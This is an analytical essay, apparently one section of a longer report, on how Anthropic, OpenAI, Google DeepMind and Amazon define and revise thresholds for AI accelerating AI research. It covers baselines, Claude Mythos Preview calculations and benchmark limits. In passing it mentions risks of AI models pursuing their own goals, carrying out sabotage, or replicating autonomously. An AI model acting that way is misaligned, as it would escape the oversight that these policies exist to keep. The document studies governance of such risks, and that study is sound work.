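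Applying the criterion means judging the same system twice, first by what the words meant when the author published them and then by their new meaning. If the verdicts agree, the change has made little difference so far. If they differ, the next step is to check whether the reason for the difference would also hold in the opposite case. Counting the 15 hours of reviewing passes this test. It lowers the automated share now, but the same principle would raise the share again if a later tool took over the reviewing, and the company would have to accept that too.

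Suppose the rule is meant to make a company retrain its programmers once half of their work has been automated. Redefining the job as the remaining 46 hours would defeat that purpose, because 54 of the original 100 hours have already been automated. Restarting the count ignores all earlier automation, so it can delay the rule but never make it apply sooner. The company could still use the new weights to predict the effect of its next tool, provided that it kept track of how they relate to the old ones.

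The criterion depends partly on what a company would have done in a case that never arose, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the company announced the change before it knew the result and its record of past changes. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, five in a row would all loosen it only about 3 per cent of the time. That assumption may be wrong, because people writing rules for a new danger they know little about might sensibly start too strict. A run of loosening changes therefore doesn't prove evasion, but it is a reason to examine each change more closely. Timing can also cast doubt on a good reason. The 15 hours of reviewing are real work, but a company that first thought of counting them a week after its tools reached 64 per cent would need to explain why it hadn't done so earlier.

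## What the AI research thresholds say and how they were rewritten

Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold in February, April and July 2026. Its public log covers revisions since 2023 and gives reasons for most of them, so outsiders can compare each change with the threshold's purpose. Other companies' thresholds differ from Anthropic's in what AI must do, the baseline for comparison, and whether AI must have caused the result.

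### What each company's threshold says

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Zinner still treated it as the current policy on 12 November. Anthropic can meet the policy's AI research threshold in two ways. One is the substitution test, which is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

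The rate test requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to AI research. The second is the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such a contribution. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

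Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined 9-fold increase. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

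The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its model o1 to its successor o3. In August 2026 the company was preparing a new version.

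Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. The first is AI that speeds up AI development enough to make progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The second is AI that can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. Amazon's threshold, published in February 2025, is AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. Meta's framework, published the same month, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI research.

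| Threshold | What AI must do | Compared with | How much | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Be able to replace its research scientists and engineers | Its own staff, with no date | All of them | Cost within a factor of five |
| Anthropic, rate | Speed up AI capabilities as a whole | The rate expected without AI's help, and the fastest extended rate seen without it | Double | AI plausibly a substantial cause; further acceleration likely |
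| OpenAI, High | Assist every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | As much as a mid-career engineer would | None |
| OpenAI, Critical (rate) | Bring about a generational improvement | Equivalent progress in 2024 | A fifth of the time | Lasts several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress | Historical rates | Substantially | AI used to accelerate development |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do the work of any team improving AI | Teams at Google, with no date | All of it | About the same cost |
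| Amazon | Replace researchers and automate frontier development | Human researchers, with no date | All of it | The resulting models pose severe risks |

Of these four companies, only OpenAI names a baseline year, 2024, so small gains from successive models accumulate. If two successive models each make researchers 30 per cent more productive, the researchers end up 69 per cent more productive than in 2024 (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). If a good assistant is worth a 50 per cent gain, the second model reaches OpenAI's High level, although neither model would reach it if compared with the previous year's practice.

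The substitution tests don't specify a date, so the staff they refer to can change. A company that dismissed every researcher a model could replace would never meet the test, no matter how many of its original researchers had gone, because the model couldn't replace those who remained. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but ordinary hiring could have a milder version of the same effect if the company stops recruiting for work that agents do well and keeps recruiting for work they do badly.

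The thresholds also set different cost conditions. If a research team costs $10 million a year and a model could do all of its work for $40 million, the model would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's looser condition is more cautious because it takes effect before replacing the staff would save money.

The speed-ups also differ widely. With the 9-fold yearly baseline in Anthropic's example, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year, while working five times as fast would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI doesn't measure progress this way, and it requires the pace to last only several months. Even so, its Critical level describes a much more extreme situation than Anthropic's threshold, while its High level would probably be reached earlier.

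Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes another combination, AI that could drive software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If better algorithms each year halve the computing power a company needs for training, then tripling that pace would cut it to an eighth each year. The measure leaves out growth in computing power, so a company couldn't reach the threshold just by buying more chips. According to Forethought, a tripling would probably require AI that can automate more than three-quarters of the tasks in AI research.

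### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation but no separate one for AI research. Autonomous replication and adaptation meant, roughly, a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. A model that reached the threshold would have needed ASL-3 safeguards, the next step up on the company's scale of AI Safety Levels.

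In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but would not automatically trigger the safeguards. According to Anthropic's log, the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that autonomous abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3.

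The same revision added a threshold for AI research. A model could reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms, so a company that doubles its computing power and halves the amount it needs for a given result has scaled up four-fold. Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. It estimated that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

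Because the threshold is the square of the baseline, it is very sensitive to how the baseline is estimated. A baseline of 9-fold a year gives a threshold of 81-fold, and a baseline of 35-fold gives 1,225-fold.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two, with different safeguards for each part. AI R&D-4 covered the automation of entry-level research, and AI R&D-5 covered the acceleration of effective scaling. The split made sense because the two abilities could arrive years apart. A model might do a junior researcher's job well without coming close to doubling the pace of progress, particularly if a lack of computing power was slowing research.

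In that revision, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It instead promised only to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat groups. That is a reasonable point about capabilities, but the old commitment had forced the company to write each test before it had a model that might pass it, when it knew less about what the result would be.

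### An argument in place of prespecified tests

The October 2024 revision also changed how Anthropic decided whether a model had reached a threshold. The 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. Since the revision, the company has had to make an affirmative case, using whatever evidence is relevant, that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold.

Anthropic gave several reasons for this. Tests written in advance may miss new risks, or may be much easier than the dangerous task and so raise false alarms. The company's most accurate tests also changed so often that asking its board to approve each one was impractical. Suppose a model reaches the threshold when it solves five of ten listed programming problems. A model that could do little research might solve them because it saw the answers in training, while one that could do a great deal might fail because of an awkward test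 setup.

Anthropic had already run into such problems, according to the review it published with the 2024 revision, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, although the policy arguably required an amendment first. The policy also required a safety margin, so that a model would stay below a threshold even if the company scaled it up sixfold. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin, and it said that its methods could not predict this with confidence. The new policy required only an informal estimate.

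Critics objected that the "if" in the if-then commitment no longer depended on the result of any particular test. Outsiders can compare the score on a test fixed in advance with the rule, but the company is the first to judge whether an overall argument is good enough, and it may lose money if it decides the argument is not. Some critics had also expected the policy to become more specific as the science improved, and thought it had become vaguer.

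The new rule was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic had to show that a model was far from the threshold, and doubt should have counted against the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and stated on 10 February that the model did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research. It added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

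If a company can barely rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it has a weak case that the model is sufficiently far from it. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. It still did much of what crossing that threshold would have required, the "then" in Karnofsky's terms. In a report published that day, it identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how it had reduced them. It had promised such a report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

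This is better than ignoring the doubt and safer than waiting for proof. But someone who read only the official determinations would have learned that the model was below the threshold, and might not have realized how close the decision was.

### Three wordings in five months

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the threshold for entry-level research. Its only AI research threshold was for systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. As a working definition, Anthropic would consider the threshold reached when it judged that a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one.

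Dropping the threshold for entry-level research left a considerably higher one in place, just as Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had met the lower one. However, version 3.0 had a separate entry for AI systems with the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage. This entry covered much of the danger that AI R&D-4 had been meant to address, and it applied as soon as sabotage was plausible, whether or not the system could do a researcher's job. Anthropic planned to report on this risk regularly, but it no longer had to decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

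Anyone who followed these policies should have expected revisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that accompanied the new version, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

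The February definition lasted less than six weeks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, added the substitution test for the company's entire research staff and rewrote the rate test. The company would now meet the rate test if it observed or expected progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. This counterfactual baseline replaced the fixed baseline of 2018–2024. The new version also required AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling, and the trend to be one that "could" lead to even greater acceleration.

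Anthropic described the change differently in two places. On its policy page, it called the change a minor update that did not significantly alter the substance. Readers had pointed out that "compress two years" of progress into one could mean doubling aggregate capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said it meant the former. In the log at the end of the policy, it called the April changes mostly clarifications but said the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

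The log is more accurate. Neither account mentions that the 2018–2024 baseline was removed, although the policy page links to a marked-up copy that shows the change. Suppose progress averaged 1.0 a year from 2018 to 2024, and a boom in computing power would raise it to 1.5 even without AI's help. If AI lifts the actual rate to 2.2, the February test, read as a test of total progress, is met because the rate has more than doubled since 2018–2024. The April test is not met, because it requires twice the rate without AI, or 3.0. If progress would have slowed without AI, the April test is easier to meet than the February one.

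There is a good case for the counterfactual baseline, because the threshold is about what AI contributes, and a comparison with 2018–2024 would also pick up the effects of a spending boom or a chip shortage. But nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction on biological weapons. Under its July policy, the test is whether a model lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. A footnote gives a world "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means.

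The threshold also changed from describing a model to describing a trend, and Anthropic has not fully updated other parts of the policy to match. Several of its firmest remaining promises concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross the AI research threshold. For instance, if Anthropic has developed such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The definition fitted in February, when the threshold described what a single model could do. Since April, Anthropic has been able to meet the rate test because of its overall pace, without identifying any model as highly capable.

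Version 3.4 followed in July. It added the second baseline, the fastest extended rate of progress seen without significant help from AI, and the trend now had to "seem likely" to lead to greater acceleration, where in April it was enough that it "could". The three rate tests are easier to compare in symbols. Let *r* be the actual rate of progress, *h* the average rate from 2018 to 2024, *c* the rate expected without AI's contribution, and *f* the fastest extended rate seen without it. Leaving aside the conditions about causes and future trends, the tests are:

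February: *r* ≥ 2*h*
April: *r* ≥ 2*c*
July: *r* ≥ 2*c* and *r* ≥ 2*f*

Anything that meets the July test also meets the April test, so the July revision could only make the rate test harder to meet. The July test will usually be at least as hard as the February test too, because the fastest stretch of a period is at least as fast as the period's average. For example, if progress ran at 0.8, then 1.0, then 1.3, with each rate lasting the same few generations of models, twice the average rate would be about 2.07 and twice the fastest rate would be 2.6.

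The second baseline partly restores what the April version had removed. Once AI contributes significantly to all AI research, no company will observe further progress without it, and *f* will stop changing. But Anthropic doesn't say when AI's contribution became significant. If it decides this happened only in 2026, the fast progress of 2025 counts towards *f* and raises the threshold. This is plausible, since Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025.

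### If AI only keeps progress steady

Anthropic explained the July change with an unusual case. Suppose the average rate of AI progress in 2018–2024 and the fastest rate sustained without AI's contribution were both 1.0. Progress continues at 1.0, but without AI's contribution it would now be only 0.5, perhaps because the easy discoveries have run out or companies can no longer increase their computing power as quickly. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but an observer who looked only at the results would see nothing unusual.

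| Version | Rate needed | Actual rate | Rate test met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | 2.0 (twice the 2018–2024 rate) | 1.0 | No |
| 3.1, April | 1.0 (twice the rate without AI) | 1.0 | Yes |
| 3.4, July | 2.0 (twice the fastest earlier rate, which is the higher baseline) | 1.0 | No |

The first row assumes that version 3.0 tested total progress, as Anthropic later said it had intended. If the February definition had been about researchers' productivity, the answer might have been yes. In April, someone could also have argued that a steady trend did not meet the final condition about greater acceleration, but the weak wording "could lead" would have made that hard to defend.

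Anthropic writes that it would not consider the threshold crossed in this case. One might have good reason to expect steady progress as long as the slowdown from other causes kept cancelling out the speed-up from AI. The company intends the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it admits has been hard to put into words.

This reason fits well with the original concern that other threats would develop faster than the safeguards against them. If progress stays at 1.0, safeguards that a company planned for that pace will still be ready in time.

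One objection is that the new wording delays the trigger until AI does far more of the work. Suppose the rate without AI falls to 0.5 and stays there while AI's contribution keeps growing.

| Period | Rate without AI | AI multiplies it by | Actual rate | April rate test | July rate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | Not met | Not met |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.0 | Not met | Not met |
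| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | Met | Not met |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | Met | Met |

On observed progress alone, the July test takes effect two periods later than the April test. By then, three-quarters of all progress depends on AI. The steady rate in the third period may also not last. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown and then ends, the rate without AI returns to 1.0, AI doubles it, and progress jumps to 2.0. Anthropic would then have to complete its most ambitious security research when it had the least time to do it.

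Anthropic has a partial answer, because either an expected or an observed doubling can meet its threshold. A company that saw the shortage ending, or noticed AI's multiplier rising from 2 to 3, could declare the threshold met before the fifth period. This depends heavily on forecasts and on the company's willingness to act on them. In November, Anthropic did say that it had met its threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

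The argument from steady progress also does little to settle worries about oversight. In the third period, researchers may already have lost track of how their own systems work, whatever the pace of progress. Anthropic's policy covers some of this under a separate heading, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. That heading applies to systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access, regardless of the rate of progress.

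Adding an earlier threshold would be a more direct remedy. Every version of the policy since February has said that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and that trigger less demanding requirements. A threshold that applied whenever AI doubled the rate of progress, with lighter duties than the main threshold, would cover the steady case without treating it as runaway acceleration. As of July, Anthropic had not added such a threshold.

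### Was the July change a correction?

The July change does reasonably well by the criterion for telling a correction from an evasion. The reason for it comes from the threshold's purpose of detecting acceleration that feeds on itself. The same reason would count against Anthropic if the pace of progress had not yet doubled but was clearly about to take off, and the word "expect" allows for that case. But everything Anthropic added in July made the test harder to meet. It did not add a clearer rule about when an expected doubling counts, which the same reason would have supported equally well.

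The timing is more awkward. The new wording took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models as of 15 July. METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold even under the new wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses the updated threshold near the beginning, in a section on changes to the policy. But the company revised the test when it was already close to having to apply it, which makes it harder to tell whether it did so for a good reason or for convenience.

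Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the new wording for AI research "harder to parse but fine". He was more worried about the general habit of changing thresholds. He expected that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the laboratory would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He also expected laboratories to act if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, so he took the policies seriously but not literally.

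Mowshowitz accepted that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since a rule that nobody can ever loosen has to start out lax. But he thought they should need a much stronger reason to do so when an event is pending, and that they should sometimes keep to a threshold they have come to think mistaken, even when doing so has real drawbacks. In July, this would have meant keeping the April wording for the August risk report and introducing the new wording afterwards. That could have raised a false alarm about a company whose progress was merely steady, but this case was hypothetical because Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

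Anthropic's revisions loosened its policy in some ways and tightened it in others. In one 2024 revision, the company removed the automatic trigger for autonomous replication but added a threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it stopped using the entry-level researcher as a benchmark. In April, it added a second way to reach the threshold, which was to replace all of a company's researchers. An extra route can only make the threshold easier to reach, but this one made little practical difference at first because replacing all the researchers is much harder than replacing an entry-level one. In July, Anthropic made the rate test harder to meet. On balance, AI has to do considerably more to reach the July 2026 threshold than to reach the lowest threshold of 2024.

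### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, also put AI research and a model's ability to survive on its own in one category, called "model autonomy". A model reached the High level if it could carry out original machine-learning research on OpenAI's own code that would take an experienced OpenAI engineer more than a month. It reached the Critical level if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency, or if it could replicate itself in the outside world.

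In April 2025 OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category and moved autonomous replication to a list of risks it would study without setting thresholds. It also replaced the month-long project with the comparison to a mid-career assistant. The older test was easier to run, since researchers could give a model such a project and look at the result. To apply the newer one, OpenAI has to estimate how much a model has changed the output of its whole research staff since 2024. But the newer test is closer to what matters, because a model might complete one long project and still be of little use in everyday research.

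In Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, the lower level was for models that could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The higher level was for models that could automate the entire process of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The later wording for automation requires only that AI can do the work of any one team at about the same cost as people. An AI system would meet this condition well before it could run the whole process cheaply, so Google DeepMind made its threshold easier to reach.

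The later wording for acceleration is harder to judge. "Substantially accelerating" could mean less than a tripling, which would make the threshold easier to reach, but "historical rates" doesn't specify which years to compare against. If progress speeds up by 30 per cent every year, it is always 1.3 times as fast as the year before, which someone might not call substantial, but almost three times as fast as four years earlier (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.86). In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration, a result that depended partly on which years it used for comparison.

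## Measuring acceleration against a baseline

Google DeepMind's October finding was about how quickly its AI systems were improving, while most of OpenAI's figures were about how much work its researchers and agents were doing. Anthropic's rate test covers the speed of improvement and also requires that AI be a plausible cause of it. People call all of these "acceleration", but a company can have one without the others.

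### Productivity, progress and cause

A researcher's productivity is how much research she completes in a given time. The rate of AI progress is how quickly the resulting systems get better. AI's share of that rate is the part that would disappear if researchers had to work without AI.

Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, the normal gain is ninefold a year, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. If AI doubles the pace at which researchers improve algorithms, efficiency grows ninefold in a year rather than threefold. If the company adds chips no faster than before, they contribute another threefold gain, and the combined gain is 27-fold, or only a year and a half of normal progress (9^1.5 = 27). To double the overall rate without adding chips any faster, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic research.

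| What changes | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Combined growth in a year | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic research | 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| AI triples the pace of algorithmic research | 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 |
| The company adds chips three times as fast | 27-fold | 3-fold | 81-fold | 2 |

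If AI triples the pace of algorithmic research, the rate of progress doubles and AI accounts for all of the increase. The company could get the same doubling by buying a great many chips, with no contribution from AI. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of algorithmic research, because testing an idea takes computing power as well as a person's time.

Productivity is hard to infer from code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July note listed on METR's *Notes* page, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity. That estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. In one simple model, research output grows with the amount of code raised to some power. With a power of one-third, eight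 times the code doubles research output, but with a power of one-sixth it adds only about 40 per cent. Even if Kwa is right, doubling individual researchers' productivity would not by itself meet Anthropic's rate test.

### A test that outsiders can repeat

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, wanted a minimum threshold that applied to every company and that outsiders could check. They measure only the rate of progress. They choose an index of AI capability, fit a baseline slope to a fixed period, and compare that baseline with the slope between a company's newest model and an earlier one.

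They chose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score for each model. Epoch AI's method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. The index can therefore compare models released years apart, even if they were tested on different benchmarks. It remains informative as long as some of its benchmarks are too hard for the best models.

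If the earlier model scored *C*₁ at time *t*₁ and the newest scores *C*₂ at time *t*₂, the new rate is

*r* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

A company crosses the threshold when *r* is at least five times the baseline rate, *r*₀, and the two models are at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the comparison uses an earlier model that is at least three months older than the new one.

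The formula assumes that normal progress adds the same number of points every year, but some measures grow exponentially. One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight in successive years, the yearly gain in hours keeps doubling even though the growth rate is constant. Anterola and colleagues would take the logarithm of such a score before applying the formula.

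Anterola and colleagues derived the fivefold pace and the three-month duration from the companies' thresholds. Anthropic's doubled rate, kept up for a year, yields two years of progress, one more than normal. OpenAI's fivefold pace adds four extra months of progress each month, so three months at that pace also yield one extra year. This assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three and that both companies start from the same baseline rate. Anterola and colleagues adopted the fivefold version because it takes more advanced AI to reach, and they wanted a floor that all the companies had already implicitly accepted.

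The two thresholds match only in the amount of extra progress. A company that progressed at twice its baseline pace for five years would gain five extra years of progress without crossing the fivefold threshold.

### The calculation for Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues applied the test to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, on 7 April 2026. The previous top model, Opus 4.6, was only 61 days older, so they used the older Opus 4.5 instead.

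| Comparison | Scores | Days | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.36 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.58 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (too close together to count) | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.85 | 3.29 |

The baseline models gained 16 points in 357 days and the newer pair gained the same amount in 134, so progress was 2.66 times as fast. Mythos Preview is well below the fivefold threshold, which required a score of about 175. A twofold test over the same period required about 157, so Mythos Preview would pass it if AI caused the speed-up.

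Anterola and colleagues took the scores from the PDF of the system card and warn that these scores are imprecise. They also drew the baseline through two models, although their procedure calls for fitting a line to a company's scores over time. Neither weakness changes the result much. If each 16-point gain were off by up to two points, the ratio would be between 2.07 and 3.43, which still passes a twofold test and fails a fivefold one.

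Epoch AI's public scores for later models can't extend this table, because Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from a different set of benchmarks. METR has published a graph of Anthropic's internal scores. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* and put its recent trend at 29 points a year. That is about 1.8 times the baseline of 16.36, if Anthropic hasn't changed its benchmarks since April.

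Another of dprkay's versions also fits the points quite well. It has a single jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump between the two models counts towards the ratio, so the 2.66 may partly reflect one unusually large step. A judge applying a twofold test would then have to decide whether that step is part of the trend.

### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Anterola and colleagues insist that the baseline come from a fixed period. They point out that if a company kept updating the baseline, progress could speed up continuously without ever departing from the trend. The table shows this for progress that speeds up by 30 per cent every year, from a rate of 1 in year zero.

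| Year | Rate of progress | Average of the two previous years | Ratio to that average | Ratio to year zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 1.47 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 2.86 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 2.86 |
| 7 | 6.27 | 4.27 | 1.47 | 6.27 |

The ratio stays at 1.47 permanently against the moving baseline, but against the fixed one it passes 2 in year three and 5 in year seven. In year seven, a company makes more than six times as much progress as in year zero, yet a test that requires a ratio of 2 against the moving baseline still hasn't been triggered.

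If progress each year is *g* times as fast as the year before, its ratio to the moving baseline, the average of the two previous years, is 2*g*²/(*g* + 1). This ratio reaches 2 only when *g* is about 1.62, so progress would have to speed up by about 62 per cent every year to pass a twofold test. A fivefold test would require the rate of progress to more than triple every year.

A fixed baseline still requires a choice of period. Anterola and colleagues consider 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic once used, and 2024 alone, which OpenAI uses. A longer period gives a more precise slope, but if progress was already accelerating, it also includes slower years, which lower the baseline and make the threshold easier to reach. For instance, a baseline of 12 points a year would have put Mythos Preview at 3.6.

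### What the rate would have been without AI

The main weakness of a fixed baseline is that it doesn't distinguish between causes. Progress could be 2.66 times as fast as in 2024 because of AI's help, a boom in chips, or a training method that people invented. A counterfactual baseline does separate AI's help from the other causes, but it can't be observed directly.

For Mythos Preview, the share of the new rate attributed to AI depends heavily on what the rate would have been without it. If the rate would have stayed at the baseline, AI accounts for about 62 per cent of the new rate (1.66 of 2.66). If better training methods alone would have doubled the rate, AI accounts for only 25 per cent (0.66 of 2.66), and the model fails a twofold counterfactual test. The model passes only if the rate without AI would have been at most 1.33 times the old one. Anyone can check the ratio of 2.66 from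 four scores and four dates, but no published record establishes what the rate would have been without AI.

A new training method could plausibly explain the acceleration. Around 2024, companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others.

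In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions whether coding agents explain the acceleration in Anthropic's models. The slope of the best scores on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's models began improving faster. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same effect of reasoning training that OpenAI's models showed a year earlier.

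This is a good reason not to infer a cause from a doubled slope. But Anthropic had already released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's account holds only if the company did not substantially expand that kind of training until later. The explanations could also both be partly right, since agents may have helped researchers expand the training.

Experiments can narrow the range. In a randomised trial, researchers assign some tasks to developers with AI and others to developers without it, then compare how long the tasks take. METR (2026) reported in February that models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down and that newer models sped developers up materially, but that the trial method was running into problems. Such a trial needs people who will still work without AI and tasks they would still do that way. It also measures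 productivity, so someone would still have to estimate how much productivity affects progress.

Anterola and colleagues suggest two indirect ways to check the cause. If AI is speeding up research, scores on tests of AI research skills should also be rising unusually fast. If a company's use of computing power jumps at the same time as its models' scores, the extra computing power may explain the higher scores. With the ninefold baseline, a company that multiplied its computing power by 27 in a year would double its rate of progress without any help from AI, as the earlier table showed.

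They also argue that the cause of an acceleration may not matter much, since faster progress brings other dangers sooner whether it comes from automated research or from more chips. This is convincing for safeguards that take a fixed time to build, but less so for measures aimed at a self-reinforcing loop, because a burst of spending on chips stops when the money runs out.

The test is also retrospective. Mythos Preview's score reflects how much earlier models helped its developers, not how much Mythos Preview could help with the next project. Anterola and colleagues accept this because it makes their threshold conservative, but it means a company learns of an acceleration only after some of it has happened.

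### When the benchmarks run out

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI's method assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, so equal steps in ability might take a model from 50 per cent to 73, 88, 95 and then 98. Going from 98 to 99 per cent therefore represents nearly 18 times as large a gain in ability as going from 50 to 51, and a few wrongly marked questions can distort the estimate of a top model's ability.

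By May 2026, Anterola and colleagues thought that METR's time horizon was close to this point, because the best models could complete all but a few of its tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The usual remedy is to add harder benchmarks, but this changes the index. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope of Epoch's index doesn't depend much on which benchmarks it includes, and say that each addition would need a fresh check. Even so, Anthropic's and Epoch's versions have diverged. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent progress on Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's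 more closely, since coding agents matter more for a feedback loop. That is sensible, but Anthropic, the company being tested, compiles that version itself.

Scores also depend on testing conditions, such as how much computing power a model may use on each question. If newer models make better use of extra computing power, raising the limit between tests will steepen the slope even if nobody has trained a better model.

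### Pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't use benchmarks. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69. Loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

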